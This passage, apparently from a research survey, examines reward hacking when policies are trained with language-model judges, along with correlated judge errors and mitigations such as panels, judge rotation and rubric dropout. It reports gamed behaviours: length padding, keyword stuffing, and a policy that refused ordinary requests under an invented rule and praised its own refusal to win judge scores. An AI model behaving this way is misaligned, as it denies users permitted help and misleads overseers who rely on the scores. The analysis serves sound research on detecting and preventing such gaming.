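Yu and colleagues write that consistent improvement across evaluators "indicates no reward hacking", and draw the same conclusion from the results with different partners. This is easier to show under their definition, which counts an improvement as reward hacking if it is confined to one partner or evaluator, or if it doesn't carry over to people. By the usual definition, a model can be reward hacking even when five judges all score it higher, if the judges share an error.

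The policy probably didn't merely learn phrases that GPT-4o overrates, since scores from Claude and DeepSeek-V3 also showed gains of about one point. These results don't rule out that the policy learned a habit that all five models overrate.

The human ratings are a better test. Annotators scored goal completion in 28 conversations from each policy, including a policy trained with the earlier SOTOPIA-π method.

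| Policy | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, combined reward | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Moving from SOTOPIA-π to the goal-only reward raised people's ratings by 0.39 and GPT-4o's by 0.37. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's ratings by another 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. With the other four language models as evaluators, this second gain was 0.56 to 0.90, also much larger than the gain in people's ratings.

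This doesn't prove reward hacking. People rated only 28 conversations per policy, far fewer than GPT-4o did, so the true difference could be larger than 0.09 or zero. But the human ratings give little support to the claim that the combined reward is better than the goal reward alone, regardless of how many language models score it higher.

The policy also wrote longer lines, which several judges might overrate. Its average line grew from 37 words after imitation to 52 with the goal reward and 77 with the combined reward. The researchers take this as evidence of richer conversation and point out that the policy didn't collapse into short, repetitive replies. The extra length could also be padding, and they didn't test whether the five judges would still prefer the policy if its lines were shorter.

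Even with GPT-4o as the judge, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set of SOTOPIA tasks. A score of 0 means that a character revealed nothing, and −10 means that it leaked a critical secret. Rewarding the exchange of knowledge may have led the policy to say too much. The average over all seven dimensions still rose.

### When gains shrink under another judge

*How2Everything* shows that gains can shrink under outside judges, although it tests single-turn instructions rather than dialogue. The policy gets a goal, a list of materials and a number of steps, then writes the procedure. The judge looks for any mistake serious enough to prevent the user from reaching the goal. In one such mistake, a model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment but left out the required 30-day wait for the other owners to respond.

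Chang and colleagues trained three policies using an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned from GPT-5's verdicts. They also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the policies before and after training. The scores are the percentage of answers without a serious mistake.

| Policy | Training judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 to 43.5 (+13.2) | 27.1 to 36.3 (+9.2) | 15.7 to 24.8 (+9.2) |
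| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 to 48.6 (+10.1) | 32.6 to 41.4 (+8.8) | 20.1 to 28.1 (+8.0) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3 to 37.9 (+10.6) | 20.6 to 31.7 (+11.1) | 13.5 to 20.3 (+6.8) |

Every policy improved under every judge, but in five of the six comparisons using a judge the policy was not trained on, the gain was smaller than under the training judge. One would expect this if the policies had learned some of the training judge's quirks along with the task.

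This conclusion depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a percentage of the starting score. As a percentage, the gain was larger under Gemini than under the training judge in five of the six comparisons. Gemini passed far fewer answers to begin with, so a small rise in points was a large percentage increase.

Another way to compare judges of different strictness is by the odds of passing, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that pass. Training multiplied Qwen3-4B's odds by 1.77 under the training judge and by 1.78 under Gemini. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 1.51 and 1.56, and for Olmo they were both 1.63. On this scale, the gains are no smaller under Gemini than under the training judge. Under GPT-5, they are smaller for the two Qwen policies but not for Olmo.

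Users care about how many more answers are good, which is best measured in percentage points. Odds are probably fairer for detecting exploitation of the training judge, because a strict judge that passes few answers will usually show a smaller rise in points. If a paper reports only how many points smaller the gain is under another judge, the difference may therefore reflect that judge's strictness.

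GPT-5 is also not a fully independent check. The training judge learned from it, and the two agreed on 90.5% of a set of 200 answers, so they are likely to share some mistakes, which makes Gemini's scores better evidence.

The training reward also included a term that kept answers close to the length of a reference procedure. In earlier runs without this term, Qwen3-8B's answers were 1.53 times as long as the references and scored 67.0 under the training judge, compared with 48.6 in the main run. Chang and colleagues attribute the higher score to length gaming. GPT-5 and Gemini rescored only the policies trained with the length term, so the check doesn't show whether these judges would also have given the longer answers higher scores.

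### A perfect ranking of three models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models to act for a user in conversations with someone whose interests conflict with the user's. For example, an agent negotiating a rental should make progress without revealing the user's maximum budget. (This is a different team from the one behind CARE.) The reward for protecting information was

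$$R=U-0.5L$$

where $U$ is progress on the user's task and $L$ is the share of private information that the other side could recover, weighted by how damaging it would be.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the training judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the main evaluation judge. As a check, the researchers rescored three trained policies with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Policy | Reward, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Reward, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Leakage, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Leakage, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
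|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.584 | 0.606 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Marin-8B | 0.535 | 0.550 | 16.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.470 | 14.3% | 17.5% |

Both judges ranked the policies in the same order by reward, which gives a rank correlation of 1.00. This is limited evidence that the judges agree, because three policies can appear in only six orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would match the first judge one time in six. With $n$ policies and no ties, the probability of a chance match is $1/n!$, which is 1 in 120 for five policies.

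The judges also disagreed about leaks, even though their rankings by reward were identical. Marin-8B leaked more than Qwen3-4B according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro but less according to Claude, so the choice of judge could change which model a user picks for a sensitive negotiation.

Claude didn't rescore the untrained models, so this check can't show whether Claude's scores would also have improved with training, or by how much. Based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores alone, a complete reversal under Claude seems unlikely because the gains were so large. Marin-8B's leakage, for instance, fell from 56.6% to an average of 13.0% over three seeds.

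The study also reports perfect rank agreement on a second task, in which the agent has to make a decision without being misled by manipulative claims. Much of that agreement is automatic, because changing the judge doesn't affect most of the score. The score depends mainly on whether the agent picked the correct option, which a program checks by matching text, and only partly on a judge's assessment of the agent's reasons.

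In a separate experiment, Huang, Chen and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and made Claude Haiku 4.5 the other party in the conversation. They included the untrained models this time, and report that Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage. That figure needs confirmation before it can be used as evidence that the gain doesn't depend on the opponent, because the trained policies' scores for task progress are almost identical to those from the experiment that changed the judge (62.32 in both for Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.72 and 55.73 for Qwen3-4B). Such a close match would be surprising if one experiment had changed only the opponent and the other only the judge.

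## When different judges share the same error

Agreement between judges is strong evidence of improvement only if their mistakes are independent. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model scored by a judge it had never trained with ranked near the top of a well-known benchmark by refusing to do what users asked.

### High scores for refusing to help

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring are better judges for training other models. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge in place of people. It scored replies to general instructions from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these examples. Some of the resulting judges scored immediately, while others, of up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning,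 then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

The researchers then used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out instructions. These were single instructions, so the results apply only loosely to longer conversations.

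Judges that didn't reason led to reward hacking at every size. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. A larger judge usually gave a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but that didn't prevent the fall either.

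The reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The reference judge's scores for policies trained with them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. But when the researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's replies, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them and praised its own refusal. The reference judge's prompt already warned about replies written to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, but the judge still missed it.

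The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, and it judged replies in pairs instead of scoring them singly. On creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. On the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, the Llama policy scored 39.1% against o3-mini. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well.

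Reading ten of this policy's replies would have shown a developer that the small model had not become an excellent writer. But if the developer had trained it with the Qwen judge and rescored it with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, all three judges would have rated it as one. The judges were also not fully independent, since GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and the Qwen judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B.

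### Agreement with the reference judge didn't predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues tried several variations to find out why the reasoning judges behaved differently. The table gives each training judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 test examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
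| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 0.860 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.893 | Kept rising |

A developer who chose a judge only by its agreement with the reference judge would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, but the policies trained with it ended with low scores from the reference judge. The third and fourth judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally well, yet the policies trained with them also ended with very different scores.

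GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each instruction. The rubrics raised agreement, especially for a judge without fine-tuning (from 0.417 to 0.609), but policies still exploited the fine-tuned judge that used them. Reasoning length mattered more. The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Reward hacking was worst with the shortest reasoning, and only the policies trained with the longest-reasoning judge consistently got high reference scores.

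Pairwise judging produced the same difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges, and training with it took about six times as long. The Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge also relied on text aimed at the judge. It scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%).

One plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate another's reasoning learns its weaknesses as well as its standards. The policy then exploits weaknesses that both judges share, and both scores rise. A judge without that training has more weaknesses that the evaluation judge doesn't share, so a policy that exploits them scores lower with the evaluation judge. The study doesn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, training a small judge to match the evaluation judge more closely can make the evaluation less useful,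 because the two scores no longer diverge when the policy exploits the small judge's weaknesses.

### Exploits that work across model families

Mathematics offers a clearer test of whether exploits carry over, because an answer key shows which replies are wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the answer key, and train on those it accepted. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were correct both before and after.

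Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the increase was much smaller for Llama than for the training judge. The last row shows a strict panel that accepts an answer only if all three families do. It still accepted more than half the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over three runs.

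That failure happened mostly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own. If their errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568). Correlation between the judges' errors added about eight percentage points.

Using the panel as the training judge didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three members accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

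Zhou gives a general argument for why this happens. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. If the policy learns to write more plausible wrong answers, every judge becomes more likely to accept them. Under a majority vote, a unanimity rule or an average, an extra vote in favour can never hurt an answer, so the panel becomes more likely to accept them too. Zhou assumes that plausibility is the only thing the judges' errors have in common. Real judges also have quirks of their own, and a panel can reduce their effect.

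The problem was much smaller when the policy was usually right. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B answered about 84% of a separate set of problems correctly, and the share of answers the judge accepted was only about nine percentage points higher than the share that were correct. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy that judged itself, the exploit appeared in only three of five runs.

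### How many independent judges a panel contains

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers carry, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of judges. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For three judges whose errors correlate at 0.6, that is 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. However many judges join the panel, its value can't exceed $1/\rho$.

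| Correlation between errors | Three judges | Nine judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

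The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had been equally accurate but made independent errors. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two similar tests the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

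Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed with each other. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, when the same judges chose between pairs of chatbot replies with fixed correct answers. Kohli didn't test open-ended conversation and warns that the correlation may differ there.

Asking one judge several times helps even less than asking several judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on deliberately misleading comparisons. For the smallest judge, a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

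**Shared bias.** The formula describes errors that vary from reply to reply. A bias that all the judges share is a separate problem, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Wang, Hao and colleagues write a judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise. If the bias is split into a part $B$ that all the judges share and a part $b_i$ that belongs to judge $i$, the average score of $k$ judges is

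$$\bar J=Q+B+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(b_i+\varepsilon_i)$$

where $Q$ is the reply's quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is judge $i$'s noise. Adding judges shrinks the last term if their separate errors are independent and average out to zero. It leaves $B$ as it was.

Suppose a reply to Emily deserves a 5, and three judges all overrate it by one point because it ends with a warm reassurance. The judges also have individual errors of +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, so they give it 6.6, 5.6 and 5.8. The average is 6, because averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared one. The scores look reliable because they are close together.

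*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 whose members agreed so closely that using the median instead of the mean offered no clear advantage. But the panel was consistently stricter than human expert panels, and the researchers used 300 expert scores to correct it. Uniform strictness like this would cancel out in GRPO, but a shared bias toward reassuring replies would still affect training.

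Measuring the correlation between judges' errors before training may also underestimate it for the trained policy's replies. Researchers usually measure it on ordinary replies, but training steers the policy towards replies that the judge overrates. If other judges overrate them too, the panel's errors will overlap more at the end of training than at the start.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

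Models from the same company tend to share errors, and so do accurate models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer and sharing an underlying architecture each raised this figure by about seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

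Taking the best model from each of three companies does not ensure that a panel's judges are independent. In Kohli's study, the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, fewer than the full panel was.

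Neither study establishes why strong models converge. One likely reason is that they are trained on similar text. Another is that developers train models on other models' outputs, as Liu and colleagues did when they built their judges.

Judges can also make the same mistake because they all lack the same information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that could see a source document with judges that couldn't. Even the worst judge with the document had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it and 0.5 for guessing. In dialogue, judges that see only the latest reply may all praise a suggestion because they can't see that the user asked three turns earlier not to be given advice.

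A flaw in a shared rubric also affects every judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't make the judges more independent. In Kohli's test, doing so raised the correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

The whole current generation of models may be bad at some tasks. If leading models are as poor at recognising humanlike chat as Zhang, Sun and colleagues found, a panel of them would judge naturalness poorly, even if they came from many different companies.

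### What a cross-family panel still contributes

A mixed panel reduces errors that belong to a single judge or family. Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour replies from their own model family. They found that changing the mix of families on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. In a balanced panel, one judge from the same family and three from other families assess each reply, so much of the advantage cancels. Some remains because the preference varied in size, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

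Panels can also be more consistent than single judges. Feng and colleagues found improvements of up to 15% in their consistency tests, though the judges on a consistent panel can still share a bias.

Some exploits work much better on one model family than on another, and a panel of judges from different families might catch those. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics separately with different judges that couldn't see the correct answers. Between steps 101 and 150, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 47% of the wrong answers written by the policy it was training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 76%, and OLMo-2-7B accepted 89%, although the three judges are about the same size. Each policy faced only its own judge, so the experiment doesn't show how a panel of the three would have done.

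Disagreement on a panel is often more informative than agreement. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the pairs where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of those where they disagreed, so developers can have people review contested replies first. This does not catch replies that every judge wrongly accepts. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes estimating when a panel's errors are likely to overlap and checking the risky acceptances against evidence, even though the judges agree.

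A panel of strong models from different companies is therefore a better reference than one cheap judge, but its judgments are still models' opinions. Mahmoud and colleagues call their own panel of three "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

### Checks that don't use a judge

The most reliable check is an answer key, where one exists. Wang trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The share of the policy's held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, no policy's average accuracy rose more than four points above its starting level.

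Wang also repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, so the judges were at least part of the reason that policy had not improved before. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with this reward, so the judges alone can't explain why it failed to improve, though they may still explain why it got worse.

A program can check parts of some conversations in the same way. It can confirm that an assistant booked the right train or chose the right option in a negotiation, but it can't confirm that the assistant was kind to the user.

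Zhou made a judge behave more like an answer key by having it write down its own answer before comparing. With this method, Qwen3-4B accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. It accepted 71.9% when Zhou only told it to work out the solution and reject doubtful answers. A judge that only checks whether an answer matches its own can't be persuaded by a plausible explanation, but it has to be able to solve the problem.

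Having the judge write its own answer first probably won't work for empathy, because two good replies to the same message rarely match. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts already tell the judge to do this, and GPT-4.1 still gave Liu and colleagues' pairwise-trained policy a score of 86.2%. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests having the judge commit to a rubric instead of an answer.

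For dialogue, one measure that needs no judge is the probability a policy gives to replies that people wrote. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports that this probability fell sharply when a policy was trained against a small judge. Simple counts are even easier to compute. A script that tracked how often Liu and colleagues' Llama policy refused harmless requests or praised its own answers would have revealed the problem. Such counts catch only the habits that someone thought to look for, so a person still needs to read a sample of conversations at intervals during training.

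Human ratings don't depend on a model's judgement, but they are slow, especially for replies of similar quality. The graduate-level raters in Feng and colleagues' study took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers from the same model, so 300 comparisons would take one person about 52 hours. Obvious failures take far less time to spot, and anyone who read a few of the refusals that GPT-4.1 preferred to Gemini's creative writing would have seen that they were refusals.

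## Changing the judge during a training run

Outside judges and human ratings can show that a policy has exploited its training judge, but they don't prevent it. Changing the judge during training makes exploitation harder, because a trick that works at one step may get no reward at the next. Some changes are forced, because companies retire and update the models that developers use as judges.

The table compares five deliberate changes for a group of eight replies, assuming that each judge scores a whole reply in one call.

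| Change | Judge calls for eight replies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average three judges | 24 | Tests with reward models |
| Draw one judge at random for each group | 8 | Almost none |
| Move to a stronger judge late in training | 8, at a higher price after the move | Indirect |
| Send only uncertain pairs to a judge | About 5, if 18% of the 28 pairs are uncertain | Instruction following |
| Drop some criteria at random | 8 | Medicine and science |

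None of this evidence comes from open-ended dialogue.

### Averaging judges or drawing one at random

As with evaluation panels, averaging several judges' scores reduces their individual errors but not the ones they share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied the idea to reward models before prompted judges were common in training. It used Gao and colleagues' method, in which a much larger reward model stands in for people. Three judges require three times as many calls as one. *JudgePanel* (2026) reduces the number of calls by training one compact judge to write out a whole panel's discussion before scoring. The policy is then trained against a single fixed judge again, so it may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

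Averaging judges' scores also gives more influence to the judge whose scores vary most. Suppose one judge gives two replies 2 and 8, while another gives them 7 and 6. The averages are 4.5 and 7, so the second reply ranks higher, as the first judge preferred. If the developer standardises each judge's scores within the group before averaging, the opposite preferences cancel and the replies tie.

Drawing one judge at random takes no more compute than using a fixed one. If only one of three judges overrates a habit, the model is over-rewarded for it about a third of the time. Over many steps, the effect should resemble averaging the judges' standardised scores, though each update is noisier.

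When the judge is drawn at random, the same judge has to score the whole rollout group. Suppose four replies are equally good, but a lenient judge gives two of them 8 and a strict judge gives the other two 6. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training favours the first two only because the lenient judge scored them. If one judge scores all four, its leniency cancels out.

Developers can vary the judge's prompt in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote an agent's instructions. The judge gave extra credit for certain keywords, so the program made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them, which raised the score without adding meaning. A judge with a differently worded prompt might not have rewarded the same words.

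*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a software library that offers prompt rotation as a built-in defence, drawing a new judge prompt at random for each call. If each call scores a single reply, replies in the same group can be scored with prompts of different strictness, which brings back the problem of mixed scales. Rotation needs few extra resources and could plausibly help, but there seems to be no published experiment that compares a rotating judge with a fixed one with the rest of the training unchanged.

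### Moving to a stronger judge late in training

A developer could start training with a cheap judge and switch to a better one only when exploitation becomes likely. If the better judge costs 20 times as much per call and scores only the last quarter of the run, judging costs 5.75 times as much as using the cheap judge throughout, instead of 20 times. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, policies trained with a weak and a strong judge were almost equally good until about step 200, which suggests that using a weaker judge early might do little harm.

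The switch to a stronger judge has to come while the policy still sometimes writes replies without the unwanted habit. If all eight replies to Emily end with the same empty reassurance, the stronger judge gives them all lower scores, and the reduction cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average score.

In separate runs of Wang's mathematics experiments, accuracy stayed flat when the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, supplied the reward throughout, and fell under weaker judges. These results give some indirect support for switching to a stronger judge during training, since they suggest that a stronger judge can limit damage. They don't show that it can repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a weaker one.

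Another precedent is iterated RLHF, in which developers retrain the reward model between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a reference reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. If the same holds for prompted judges, restarting with the better judge may be safer than switching to it partway through.

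### Sending only uncertain comparisons to a strong judge

A developer can choose the judge for each reply instead of changing judges at a set time, using a scorer that needs little compute for most replies and a judge that needs more when the scorer is unreliable. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, presented at NeurIPS 2025.

The reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, compares two replies and estimates the difference in their rewards. It also estimates how much the pair differs from its training data. If that difference exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. DeepSeek-R1 isn't used when the replies resemble the training data but have similar estimated rewards, because people might disagree about them too and a stronger judge may not help.

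The advantage of reply $i$ is its average difference from the other replies in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} d_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of replies, four in this study, and $d_{ij}$ is the estimated difference in reward between replies $i$ and $j$. The judge and the reward model can both contribute to the same group because the researchers convert the judge's verdicts to the reward model's scale. A tie counts as 0 and a win as a nearly certain preference.

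If a win declared by the judge counts as 99% certain, the reward difference between the two responses is $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6. A pair on which the reward model is 60% confident has a difference of about 0.4, so the judged pair has roughly 11 times the effect.

The researchers first tested the method on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs with known preferences. When they sent the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 90.6% and scoring took 540 seconds. Sending a random 42.5% of pairs took 541 seconds, but accuracy was only 89.1%. The reward model alone was 87.3% accurate, and DeepSeek-R1 alone was 92.3% accurate.

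They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 general instructions. As a control, some runs sent random pairs to the judge. All three benchmarks in the table use language-model judges.

| Reward used in training | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
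| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs judged | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs judged | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Having DeepSeek-R1 judge the uncertain pairs worked better than having it judge random ones in most comparisons, but the gains over the reward model alone were at most 1.7 points on the two win rates. Having it judge a random 6.4% of pairs lowered the Arena-Hard result by 1.6 points, even though it is the more accurate scorer. Either chance can produce differences of that size or mixing the two scorers did some harm. The researchers didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so the results don't show how much of a strong judge's benefit this method keeps.

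For dialogue, the method's main weakness is that a reward model can be confidently wrong. A padded, reassuring reply may look much like the reward model's training data, and then the method would never send it to the stronger judge.

### Changing the criteria at every step

A training run can also keep the same judge model but change which criteria count toward the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All the replies in a group get the same reduced rubric, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no calls.

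Randomly removing criteria makes the reward noisier for replies that depend on one criterion. Suppose one reply leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers suggest that the extra noise makes the policy slower to learn tricks aimed at one criterion, though they call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

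In one experiment, Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also scored the policies on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

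| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score but reduced the later decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so most of the decline remained. For the smaller policies, the late average rose by 0 to 5.3 points, and which dropout rate worked better depended on the subject and the policy's size. Each condition was run once.

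Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. In science, the best version trained without dropout scored about 10 points higher than the average late in training with dropout. So dropout is most useful when a developer can't regularly check scores with a stronger judge to find the peak.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. Emily's rubric might reward both "acknowledges her tiredness" and "shows awareness that she is tired". Dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time, and in all other cases at least one still rewards the same sentence. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time. In the experiments, this version gave higher scores than ordinary dropout for every policy size and both subjects.

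Dropping too many criteria can leave out important parts of quality. In medicine, dropping 60% of them gave an average score late in training that was 0.5 points lower than without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies lowered the average further, to 27.0, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was already exploiting.

### When a judge is retired or updated

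A developer who uses a hosted model doesn't control how long it will be available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the evaluation judge for several of *QUBRIC*'s main results, before Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran further experiments. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for the new tables, including the one comparing three training judges, and rescored the starting policy with it. The table shows the effect on the legal benchmark.

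| Evaluation judge | Starting policy | Trained policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.97 | 62.82 | +8.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.1 | 41.3 | +4.2 |

Under the new judge, the starting policy scored almost 17 points lower, although its weights hadn't changed. Comparing its old score with the trained policy's new one would make training look harmful, with a fall from 53.97 to 41.3. The gain from training shrank by more than half. The new judge's strictness doesn't fully explain this, because the gain also fell as a share of the starting score, from 16% to 11%.

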